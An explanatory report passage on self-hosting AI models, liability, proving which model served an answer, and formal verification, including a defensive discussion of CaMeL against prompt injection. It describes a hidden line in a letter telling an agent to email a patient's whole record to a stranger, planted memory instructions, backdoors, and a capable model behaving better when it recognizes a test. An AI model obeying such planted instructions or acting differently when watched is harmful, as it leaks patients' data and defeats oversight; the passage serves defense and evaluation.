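New models can make this harder because the software for running them is often unfinished. Cornelißen notes that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, so far supports Ergo only in a pre-release version. Running a downloaded model can also mean running someone else's code. The loading instructions for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, for example, turn on a setting that lets code supplied with the model run on the user's computer. A careful host can read this code beforehand, and a programmer can understand it, unlike the weights.

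The self-hoster also loses the provider's monitoring for misuse. If a clinic employee used a rented model to write fraudulent letters to elderly patients, the provider might notice the pattern and suspend the account. If the model ran on the clinic's own server, nobody would notice unless the clinic monitored its use. This loss is partly a consequence of keeping records private, since a provider that can recognize fraud in a customer's requests can usually read the records in them as well.

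The loss of the provider's supervision matters most to outsiders, so self-hosting can make its user safer while putting everyone else at greater risk. A criminal may choose to self-host because nobody is watching, and open-weight models are now capable enough to make this attractive. On cyberattack and defense skills, the best of them are six to seven months behind the best closed models (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Someone with enough hardware can therefore do now, without supervision, what closed models could do under their provider's supervision six to seven months ago.

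### Who answers when it fails

A clinic that downloads a free model usually has no seller to sue and has received few promises. Amazon's license allows more than many others do, but Cornelißen explains that Amazon does not intend, design or test Ergo for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Anyone who builds such a system with Ergo does so at their own risk.

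By running the model itself, the clinic gives up a claim against Anthropic for a wrong dose, but Anthropic's cap would have limited that claim to a year's fees, or $5,760 in the example. Losing the uncapped copyright indemnity is more serious, although the clinic would also no longer owe the provider an indemnity for the records it submits.

By hosting the model itself, the clinic takes on more responsibility toward patients and outsiders. It was already answerable as the deployer for how it used the model's output, and as the host it must also run the system with reasonable care. If records leak because nobody installed a security patch, the clinic has no provider to share the blame. Amazon's license also requires human oversight, testing and notice to users when a model is used for medical decisions. A clinic that sent the model's letters without reading them would breach those terms, and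 an injured patient's lawyer could cite the breach as evidence of carelessness.

The cyclist may be worse off as well. If the clinic's insurer excludes AI and the clinic cannot pay for all her injuries itself, she has to recover the rest from the developer. She has some chance in Europe, because Amazon licenses Ergo to Europeans through a company in Luxembourg and the exemption for non-commercial free software probably would not apply.

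Making the self-hoster answer for the system has some merit. The clinic can install repairs, restrict access and have a doctor read each letter, and no liability cap now protects it from the cost of neglecting these measures. But it cannot retrain a model with a trillion parameters or find out why the model sometimes omits a warning about drowsiness. Self-hosting leaves liability for such defects with a party that can do little more than catch the mistakes one letter at a time.

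## Proving which model ran and who could see the data

A clinic that rents an AI model instead of hosting its own usually cannot tell which model answered or who saw its records. Three technical methods can give it evidence to check: hardware that signs a report of the software it has loaded, a mathematical proof attached to each answer, and random rechecking of finished answers.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) divides what a trustworthy computer can offer into integrity (the program ran as claimed), confidentiality (nobody else can read the data) and availability (the service stays up). All three methods help with integrity, so they can detect when the host runs the wrong model. Only the hardware also provides confidentiality, by hiding the clinic's records from the host. None of the methods guarantees availability, because the host can still switch the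 service off.

### Commitments

Proving that the promised model ran requires first specifying exactly which model was promised. A developer can do this by publishing a 32-byte hash of the model's weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and changing a single digit of the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same hash, so the developer cannot later pass off other weights as the same model. The published hash is a commitment, which binds the developer to the weights without revealing them.

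A plain hash hides model weights well because nobody could guess billions of numbers, but it would not hide a short message. If a provider committed to a test result by hashing "yes" or "no", anyone could hash both words and see which hash matched. Adding a long random number to the message before hashing it prevents this.

Checking a file's hash requires the whole file. A Merkle tree avoids this by splitting the file into blocks, hashing each block, and then hashing the hashes in pairs until only one remains. To show that a block belongs to the committed file, the owner reveals the block and one neighboring hash at each level of the tree. A file with a million blocks has 20 levels, so these hashes take up only 640 bytes.

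A commitment lets a self-hosting clinic detect an altered copy of Ergo by hashing its download and comparing the result with the developer's hash. Commitments are less useful on their own to a clinic that rents, because a provider could publish the hash of its best model and run a cheaper one. That clinic also needs a way to check that each answer came from the model whose hash was published.

### Attested hardware

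Some processors can run a program in a part of memory that the rest of the machine cannot read. On a server, this usually protects a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host never holds. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe such a system with an Intel processor and Nvidia graphics chips. If the clinic's provider used one, it could work like this:

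1. Measured start-up: as the virtual machine loads, the processor hashes its software and stores the results where the host cannot change them. The software then hashes the model's weights.
2. Signed report: the clinic sends a random number, so that the provider cannot reuse an old report. The processor returns the hashes and the random number, with a signature that traces back to Intel. The graphics chips produce a similar report that traces back to Nvidia.
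3. Release of keys: the clinic's software compares the hashes with the published commitments. If everything matches, it encrypts the patient's record so that only the measured software can read it.
4. Encrypted link: the record stays encrypted as it travels between the processor and the graphics chips, and from one graphics chip to another.

A developer can protect its weights in the same way, by withholding the key to them until it has checked the report. The developer can then run the model on another company's computers while keeping the weights secret.

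Software has to hash the weights because the processor does not do it automatically. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built a system that hashes an operation's inputs and outputs and adds both hashes to the signed report. It works for training and testing as well as for chat sessions. A developer could use it to prove that a model with a particular commitment got a particular score on a safety test, without releasing the model. The extra steps made common operations take less than 11% longer.

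### What the protection costs

The encryption itself slows the model little. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports a 4% to 8% loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100 chips, which shrank as inputs grew longer and the chips handled more requests together. On protected Intel processors without graphics chips, the loss was under 10%, and each token took up to 20% longer to arrive.

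Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can run protected workloads with less slowdown. Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four chips and about 3% on eight. With unmodified software, however, a single chip lost 35% to 39%. Each instruction to a protected graphics chip takes at least 12 microseconds longer, and ordinary software sends many instructions. In one synthetic test, a step with 181 separate instructions took 2.4 times as long under protection. When the software bundled the instructions, the slowdown was 4%.

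The loss also depends on reply length. On eight chips, it was 14% for replies of 256 tokens, 10% for 512 and about 1% for 2,048. For the clinic's 500-token letters, it would be about 10%. If a provider offered Claude Opus 5.5 this way and passed on the whole cost, the clinic's yearly bill would rise from $5,760 to $6,400, still a small fraction of the cost of its own server.

Protection may add more overhead for the very largest models. The Blackwell tests used one machine and excluded start-up and attestation time. When a model is spread over several machines, the protection currently blocks the fastest way for their graphics chips to exchange data.

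### What the clinic has to trust

The clinic has to trust Intel and Nvidia, because a flaw in a chip or a stolen signing key could let someone produce a genuine-looking report for the wrong software. Someone with physical access to the machine can also defeat the guarantee. Even when the memory is encrypted, a program's pattern of memory access can leak parts of a prompt. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense against this leak.

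The clinic also has to trust whoever inspected the software, because a correct hash shows only which program is running. The report would be just as valid if that program sent a copy of every record to an advertiser.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests that need a larger model than an iPhone can run, is an example of how a company can address this. Apple promises in *Private Cloud Compute* that personal data is accessible to no one but the user, "not even to Apple". It publishes every production version of the server software and records it in a log that nobody can alter without detection. An iPhone encrypts its request so that only servers running software from that log can read it. In *11th June 2024*, Willison (2024) considered these enforceable guarantees the most impressive part of the design.

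Apple could still release software that copies users' data, but the log would require it to publish that software where researchers could find it. This is much better than a contractual promise that the customer cannot check.

According to *PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. Apple designed the chips, wrote the software and controlled the signatures, so users still had to trust it not to sign a false report.

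The service now depends less on Apple alone. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new Siri runs on a custom version of Google's Gemini model and on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Private Cloud Compute now also operates in Google's data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a permanent ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. Attestation in those data centers relies on at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak users' data. If two vendors each had an independent 1% chance of losing control of their keys, the chance of both losing control would be 1 in 10,000. The real risk is probably higher, because a capable attacker might target both.

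Apple also uses conventional assurance, and commissioned an independent audit of its controls over server setup. Other companies are building similar services, and Meta uses one to summarize WhatsApp messages, as Lee and colleagues note. A service that stores nothing, as Apple says of the new Siri, also leaves its operator with less to hand over under a court order.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Attested hardware requires the clinic to trust chip makers, whereas a zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics. The provider proves that it computed its answer using the weights it committed to, without revealing them, and the clinic can check the proof on an ordinary computer. The provider still sees the patient's record, however, so the proof does not keep that data private from the provider.

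The provider first has to convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, because that is what proof systems can handle. It multiplies each weight by a large constant and rounds, so 0.37 might become 24,248. For functions that are hard to express with addition and multiplication, it uses a table of precomputed values.

The provider then proves each layer. Most of the work in a layer consists of multiplying a matrix (a table of numbers) of inputs, X, by a matrix of weights, W, to get an output, Y. Checking every multiplication separately would take far too long. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, uses a shortcut that checks them all together with one random number, z. For matrices with two rows and two columns, the check is

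Y₁₁ + zY₁₂ + z²Y₂₁ + z³Y₂₂ = (X₁₁ + z²X₂₁)(W₁₁ + zW₁₂) + (X₁₂ + z²X₂₂)(W₂₁ + zW₂₂)

where Y₁₂ is the number in row 1 and column 2 of Y, and so on. Suppose X has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), W has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the provider correctly reports that Y has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If z is 10, the left side is 19 + 220 + 4,300 + 50,000 = 54,539. The right side is 301 × 65 + 402 × 87, which is also 54,539. If the provider had reported 23 instead of 22, the left side would be 54,549 and the check would fail.

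A provider that knew z in advance could make two errors that cancel out, such as raising 22 to 23 and lowering 19 to 9. The system therefore chooses z only after the provider has committed to its numbers. It chooses from a range so large that a wrong answer has almost no chance of passing. For one matrix product in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, the shortcut reduces the number of terms to check from about 88 million to about 4 million.

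The clinic receives a proof that the committed values satisfy the equation, that each layer's output is the next layer's input, and that the weights match the published commitment, but it does not see any of these numbers.

The main difficulty is the time it takes to produce the proof. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 986 seconds to generate commitments and 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A model makes one pass for each token it writes, and the paper cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply would take about 18 days. A provider could probably save most of that time by waiting until the reply was complete and proving all its tokens in one long pass. But even 803 seconds is much longer than the few seconds a model takes to write a letter.

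Later systems make different compromises. Wang converted DeepSeek-V3 into a provable version called ZK-DeepSeek. *NanoZK*, by a different Wang (2026), proves each layer separately so that many computers can share the work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that checks only a small random sample of the computation, and compares it with a new run of zkLLM.

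| System | Measured task | Provider's time | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | 183 KB | 2.4 seconds |
| ZK-DeepSeek | One matrix product from a 671-billion-parameter model | 204,138 seconds | 32–36 KB | 0.3 seconds |
| NanoZK | One layer of a small test model | 94 seconds | 6 KB | About 2 seconds |
| Lightweight protocol | One pass, 7 billion parameters | 5.8 milliseconds to commit | 3.4 MB | 12 milliseconds |

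ZK-DeepSeek took 57 hours to prove a single matrix product, and a full pass through the model needs many of them. About 95% of that time went into proofs about the weights. A provider can reuse those proofs, so repeating the product with a new input would take about two and a half hours. Wang ran the proofs on an ordinary processor and expects graphics chips to be several orders of magnitude faster. The conversion to whole numbers also increased the model from 680 gigabytes to 2.5 terabytes and changed some of its weights slightly. The proof therefore applies to a close copy of DeepSeek-V3, and anyone relying on the original's test results would have to check that the copy performs as well.

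NanoZK keeps the full guarantee but has only handled small models. Its proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 KB. NanoZK projects that proving would take about 14 minutes for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, or about 2 minutes with 12 graphics chips. DeepSeek-V3 is more than 5,000 times as large. To save time, an auditor can check only the layers that most influence the output, but a provider that guessed which layers those were could cheat in the others.

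The lightweight protocol is fast because it neither keeps the model fully secret nor proves with certainty that the computation was correct. The provider commits to every intermediate value in the computation. The clinic then picks a random path backwards through the network, from one output to the input, and the provider reveals the values and weights needed to check each step. The clinic therefore sees a small part of the model, which a developer with secret weights may not accept.

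This worked well against a provider that ran another model. The protocol could tell Llama 2's chat version from the base version it was trained from, although their weights are very similar. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge the intermediate values, but the forgery would have failed the check on every one of the roughly 3.5 million paths they tested. However, a provider might alter only one of the 4,096 values in a layer, and a random path would have at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of detecting the change. The paper leaves compressed models, where rounding errors might mask cheating, to future work.

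The same paper describes an option in which a clinic sends its request to two competing hosts. If their answers differ, a referee has them compare their work at the halfway point, then at the midpoint of the half containing the first disagreement, and so on. In a computation with a billion steps, the referee can find the first disputed step in about 30 rounds and check that step itself. This works as long as at least one host is honest.

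### Rechecking answers at random

A simpler way to check whether the right model wrote an answer is to run the model again on the same request, but even an honest host may not produce the same answer twice. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. If a computer keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. But if it adds 0.4 + 0.4 first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. The order depends on the chip and on how many other requests it is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely next token, and produced 80 different answers.

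Their method, DiFR, measures how far an answer departs from what a trusted copy of the model would have written. A model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed, so anyone with the same seed can reproduce it. The checker feeds the finished answer through the trusted copy, adds the same noise, and computes this gap for each token:

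gap = highest total − total of the token the provider returned

Suppose the totals are 8.4 for "daily", 8.3 for "nightly" and 5.1 for "weekly". If the provider returned "daily", the gap is zero. A gap of 0.1 for "nightly" could easily come from rounding, but a gap of 3.3 for "weekly" is suspicious. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from hosts known to be honest.

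More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in the experiments. DiFR could also detect a host that had compressed the weights to 4 bits each, a common way to save money. With 300 tokens, it scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. A single letter from the clinic would therefore be long enough to check. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the honest hosts used different kinds of chips, because their answers varied more.

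The check adds almost no work for the provider and a modest amount for the checker, because reading a finished answer is faster than writing one. But the checker needs the model's weights. The clinic could hire anyone with a suitable server to check an open-weight model like Ergo, but for a closed model it would need the developer or an auditor the developer trusts. The checker would also see the patient's record, so the clinic would have to trust the checker with the data or use invented records that the host could not tell from real ones.

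The clinic should choose the seed, because a provider that could choose it afterwards could search for one that made a cheaper model's answer look like the promised model's. Without a shared seed, the clinic can still request the most likely token at every step, which removes the noise and works with existing services.

DiFR has a faster version that compares compressed records of the model's internal values and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. This version cannot show that the model generated the text, because a provider could write any text, run the right model over it, and send matching records.

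Rechecking can also find honest mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault in Anthropic's service that made its models put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and went undetected for weeks. They also cite Moonshot AI's tests of other companies' services that run its Kimi K2 model. On some of these services, the model's use of software tools was only 61% to 72% similar to the reference version's.

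### How many answers to check

Suppose a host swaps models for a fraction f of its answers and the clinic checks k answers at random. The chance that a given check misses the swaps is 1 − f, so the chance that all k checks miss them is (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If the host swaps 1% of answers, 300 checks catch it with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

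| Share of answers swapped | Chance that 300 checks catch it | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many letters the clinic sends. The clinic could check 300 of its 72,000 letters a year (0.4%), and a hospital with 100 times as many letters would also need about 300 checks. At 10,000 tokens per letter, 300 checks would use 3 million tokens and cost $4.50 at Amazon's price for Ergo. A server that the checker controls would cost more, but it would need to run only briefly.

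The host must not be able to predict which answers the clinic will check, or it will use the right model only for those. The clinic can prevent this by choosing which answers to check after it has received them. It should also check answers from busy hours, when the host has the most reason to swap models.

The formula holds only if a check always detects a swapped answer. If it detects only half of them, the clinic needs about 600 checks. A check that wrongly flags 1% of genuine answers would produce about three false alarms in 300 checks, as many as the swapped answers the clinic expects to find. The clinic would therefore need a stricter test before accusing anyone.

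Even an imperfect audit can make cheating unprofitable. In the earlier contract example, damages had to exceed $50,000 to deter cheating that saved $10,000, because the chance of being caught was 20%. If audits raise that chance to 95%, damages of a little over $10,500 are enough.

The same formula shows how hard it would be to secure the lightweight protocol against the cleverer provider. If each random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding the altered value, the clinic needs about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of finding it. At 3.4 megabytes each, the proofs would total about 40 gigabytes, nearly three times the size of the model.

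### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows that an answer was computed with the weights the provider committed to. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that it does not show whether those weights match any outside reference model or how large the model really is. Anyone can compare the commitment with the published file if the model is open-weight, but for a closed model the clinic needs an independent party to confirm that the committed weights are the ones that produced the advertised test scores.

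The intended model can also give a wrong answer. The signed report and the proof would still be valid if a letter contained a dangerous dose, or if the weights already contained a backdoor when the developer committed to them. Ruling out such behavior requires a proof about what the model does, which is much harder than proving which model ran.

The methods give only partial protection against changes to the service. An overnight update would change the hash, so the clinic's software could refuse to send records until someone had tested the new version. But the clinic could not make the provider keep running the old version. The cyclist gains little directly, although a signed record might help her show which model left out the warning.

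### The cryptography underneath

Anyone who could forge Intel's signature could produce a valid-looking report for software that never ran. NanoZK and the elliptic-curve signatures common in attestation both depend on the difficulty of a mathematical problem called the discrete logarithm, which a large enough quantum computer could solve. Some newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rely instead on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

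NIST, the US standards agency, published two lattice-based cryptography standards in August 2024: ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures. Both use lattices with extra structure, which makes the schemes faster but might also give an attacker something to exploit.

Nobody has proved that discrete logarithms or these lattice problems are hard, so someone may yet find a faster attack on either.

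If someone learns to forge today's signatures, providers can protect future reports by switching to a new kind of signature, although replacing keys built into chips may require new chips. Patient records are harder to protect because someone could copy the clinic's encrypted traffic now and decrypt it in ten years, when most of the patients will still be alive.

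## Proving how a system will behave

A signed report can prove which model wrote the clinic's letter, but not that the letter is right. Formal verification aims to prove that a system behaves a certain way on every input in a stated range. Testing checks only some of those inputs and can miss ones nobody would think to try, such as the trigger of a hidden backdoor.

### The three parts of a guarantee

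A formal guarantee requires a precise specification of what the system must or must not do, a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, and a proof that anything that fits the model meets the specification.

Suppose a tiny neural network helps control a pump that gives a patient painkillers. It takes two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, and computes

score = 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂) − 1.2

The pump raises the dose only if the score is positive. While the patient is stable, x₁ stays between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The specification is that the pump never raises a stable patient's dose, and the proof takes four steps:

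1. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and at most 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.
2. Both limits are positive, so taking the larger of zero and the difference changes nothing.
3. Doubling gives a number between 0.2 and 1.0.
4. Subtracting 1.2 gives a score between −1.0 and −0.2.

The score is therefore negative for every allowed pair of readings. Testing pairs one by one could not establish this, because there are infinitely many. But the proof does not show that real readings will stay within the allowed range. If a loose sensor reports x₁ = 0.8 while x₂ is 0.1, the score is 0.2 and the pump raises the dose. The proof is still correct, because it covers only readings of x₁ up to 0.6.

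It also assumes that a stable patient should not get a higher dose, which is a medical judgment. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). People have to answer the second question, even when mathematics can settle the first for a given model.

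### What the tools have proved about neural networks

Simple bounds like these become too loose in a larger network. For example, with the same ranges, max(0, x₁ − x₂) − x₁ equals −x₂, which is always negative. But a tool that bounds the two terms separately treats x₁ as if it could take a different value in each. It subtracts a number between 0.4 and 0.6 from a number between 0.1 and 0.5 and gets a range of −0.5 to 0.1, so it cannot rule out a positive result. If the tool splits the range of x₁ into four equal pieces and bounds the expression on each piece, the upper bound falls to −0.05, which proves that the result is always negative.

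The best current tools use a more refined version of this method, called branch and bound. They often split the problem into cases by whether each unit is on or off, meaning whether its max(0, …) returns a positive number or zero. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, about 10⁹⁰, so a tool has to rule out very large groups of them at once.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford had an early success with networks of that size, verifying properties of 45 networks trained for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and recommends one of five actions: turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or carry on. One property is that the network never advises carrying on when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some of the checks took days, and some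 never finished.

The same problems are now easy to solve. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases within a limit of 116 seconds each. The property held in 139 cases. In the other 47, the tools found a counterexample, an exact input that makes the network violate the property.

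The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94%. The table shows its results on four of the tests.

| Test | Parameters in each network | What one proof covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | A range of flight situations | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| Chatbot filter | 4,000 | A region around rewordings of one sentence | 418 proved, 662 refuted |
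| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to the pixels of one photograph | 18 of 18 proved |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to every pixel of one small picture | 123 of 200 proved |

Each proof about the network with 138 million parameters applies to only one photograph, and shows that certain small changes to its pixels cannot alter the classifier's answer. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify because they contain more complicated operations than max(0, …). The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of pictures correctly.

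The chatbot filter is the closest of the four to the clinic's problem. Software turns a sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network assigns it to one of two classes. One version handles medical questions. To build each test, researchers reworded a sentence in many ways and drew the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained all the wordings. The tool then tried to prove that the network gives every point in the box the same, correct class. It found a counterexample in 61% of cases. Some counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, so the filter may be better than this figure suggests. But a patient might phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

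Making a network easier to verify can also make it less accurate. In another of the competition's tests, the designers trained two image classifiers in a way meant to help verification. The wider network classified 85.4% of pictures correctly, compared with 83.5% for the narrower one. But α,β-CROWN could prove that the wider network's answer was correct, and would stay correct if the picture changed slightly, for only 60.3% of pictures, compared with 66.0% for the narrower network.

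The tools make mistakes. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer in the main track, the fourth-placed tool gave 94, and a new, unfinished tool gave 955. Most tools return a verdict without a proof that another program could check, and the organizers hope to require such proofs eventually. Many tools also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but real computers round numbers, so a network could narrowly break a rule in use even though a tool had correctly proved that the exact version obeys it.

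Language models are far beyond the reach of these methods. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains the basic difficulty. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts, and a verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all. To do better, it needs inputs with a structure it can describe compactly, such as a form with fixed fields. Developers could instead train a model so that a small change in input never causes a large change in output, but the paper finds that this reduces accuracy and gives weak guarantees. It is also the wrong goal for the clinic, because changing 5 milligrams to 50 in a record should change the letter.

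*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) indicates roughly how large a transformer proofs can handle. Its scaling tests went up to 265,000 parameters, at about 54 seconds per input, and a further experiment extended the method to GPT-2, which has 124 million. Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than 20,000 times as large as GPT-2. Even a tool that could handle Kimi would need a formal specification of what the model should do, and nobody knows how to write "a good referral letter" as a formula.

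### Proving the software around the model

The clinic may not need a proof about the model if other software limits what the model can do. That software is often much smaller, and people wrote it to be understood.

A shield is a program that blocks a controller's unsafe actions before they take effect. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, tested shields on simulated cars, including one that parks itself among pedestrians. The network that drives the car can be arbitrarily complex, because the proof is about the shield. But the shield relies on a model of its surroundings. A car traveling at 10 meters per second that brakes at 5 meters per second squared stops in 10 meters, so a shield might let it drive on until a pedestrian is 10 meters away. If the sensors lag by half a second, the car needs 15 meters. If the road is also wet and the brakes are half as effective, it needs 25.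 Cano Córdoba designed shields that allow for delayed observations, but someone still has to include wet roads in the model.

For AI agents, the most pressing use of this idea is against prompt injection, in which a web page or document contains hidden instructions to the model. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced a defense called CaMeL. Suppose a doctor asks an agent to read a hospital's letter and send the patient's blood results to the specialist it names, and the letter contains a hidden line telling the agent to email the whole record to a stranger. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

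1. One model sees the doctor's request but not the letter. It writes a short program that opens the letter, gets the specialist's name, looks up the address and sends the results.
2. A second model reads the letter and returns the name. It cannot send email or use any other tool.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the clinic's rules, such as one that allows patient data to go only to addresses in the clinic's directory.

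The hidden line cannot add a step, even if it completely controls the second model's output, because the program was complete before either model read the letter. The line could still make that model return the wrong name, but the clinic's rule would allow the results to go only to someone in the directory. The second model could also misread the name without any attack, and CaMeL does nothing to prevent such errors.

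CaMeL's security makes agents less able to complete ordinary tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks, but later tests found similar security and worse performance. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *Kairos* (2026) reports that 0.4% of attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 40.4% of ordinary tasks. Two of the undefended agents in *Kairos* completed 83% and 87%, but 47% and 28% of attacks on them succeeded. Both papers present rival defenses, and *SecureClaw* ran CaMeL through an adapter, so these figures may somewhat understate how well it performs.

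*Kairos* also tested Progent, a less strict defense that limits which tools an agent may use. It let through 5.4% of attacks and completed 82.1% of ordinary tasks. If an organization ran 100,000 tasks a year and one in a thousand contained an attack, at these rates CaMeL would prevent about five more successful attacks a year than Progent but fail at about 41,700 more tasks. If each failure costs $5 of staff time, CaMeL is worth it only if a successful attack costs more than about $42,000. A leak of patient records could easily cost that much. Progent's 5.4% could also rise as attackers adapt, whereas CaMeL's protection against added steps does not depend on which attacks anyone has tried.

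CaMeL's first model has to plan the whole task without seeing the data, so a better planner should complete more tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to teams of agents, expects the loss in completed tasks to shrink for this reason. But planning is much harder when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, because the plan has to allow for whatever might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), such plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for the AgentDojo tasks.

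An agent with memory is also open to delayed attacks, in which it stores an instruction planted in a document and follows it later. *SPA* (2026) addresses this by labeling everything the agent stores, so that the restrictions on a piece of data still apply when a later request uses it.

Security specialists seem to value this kind of control more than formal proof. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research what mattered most. Permission frameworks for agents ranked third, and formal verification of security properties ranked ninth. Several authors disclose that they work for companies that sell related services.

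### Cheaper proofs

Proofs about ordinary software used to be too expensive for almost everyone. The classic example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls what memory and devices other programs can use. In 2009, an Australian team finished proving that its roughly 8,700 lines of code matched their specification. The project took about 20 person-years and produced some 200,000 lines of proof. At $200,000 per person-year, that is $4 million, or about $460 per line of code.

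Language models can now write many proofs of this kind. A proof checker, such as the one in the programming language Lean, checks every step and rejects any proof with a gap, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a large benchmark in which models had to write both a program and a proof that it met a given specification. Models solved 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and 27% in Lean. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Most of these programs are tiny compared with seL4. But if AI reduced the work on a system like seL4 to one person-year, the cost would fall to about $23 a line, which a maker of medical software might well pay.

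AI also reduces the work needed to build verification tools. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, settled 3,108 cases, 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no wrong answers in the main track. Ladner and colleagues note that its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Some of the tools it beat have been in development for years.

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work shifts to writing the specification, and a proof checker cannot verify that the specification asks for the right thing. If the clinic specified only that a letter never contains a dose that isn't in the patient's record, a program that deleted every dose would pass. Someone who understands referral letters has to notice this and add a requirement that the letter list all current medicines.

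### Could anyone guarantee a general system?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a much more ambitious use of proof. A powerful AI system would come with a world model, which describes mathematically how its actions affect the world, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then produce a proof, which others could audit, that the system meets the specification. The proof might show only that the probability of harm is below some limit. Dalrymple also led Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British research program based on similar ideas. It originally planned to use powerful AI to help design and verify narrower systems for jobs such as managing an electricity grid.

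Proving how a model will behave has an advantage over testing it. A capable model may recognize a test and behave better than it otherwise would, but a valid proof about its behavior holds whether or not the model is being tested.

Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world is only as good as the description of that world. Nobody can yet calculate from a DNA sequence what an engineered virus, one of the gravest dangers, would do to people. Dickson added that a proof about a physical machine would need continual inspections to check that the machine still matched its description.

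The strength of a proof's guarantee depends heavily on the world model. Suppose a proof limits the chance of disaster to one in a million if the model is right, but there is a 5% chance that the model omits something important, in which case the chance of disaster is 10%. The overall chance is then about 0.5%, or 5,000 times the proven limit. Lowering that limit to one in a billion would make almost no difference.

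Supporters can reply that a world model can allow for many possibilities without predicting which one will occur, as the pump's model allowed for any reading within a range. This is a good answer when a system affects the world in only a few ways, such as by running a pump's motor or sending a signal to a power station. It is much less convincing for a chatbot, whose effects depend on what millions of people do after reading its answers.

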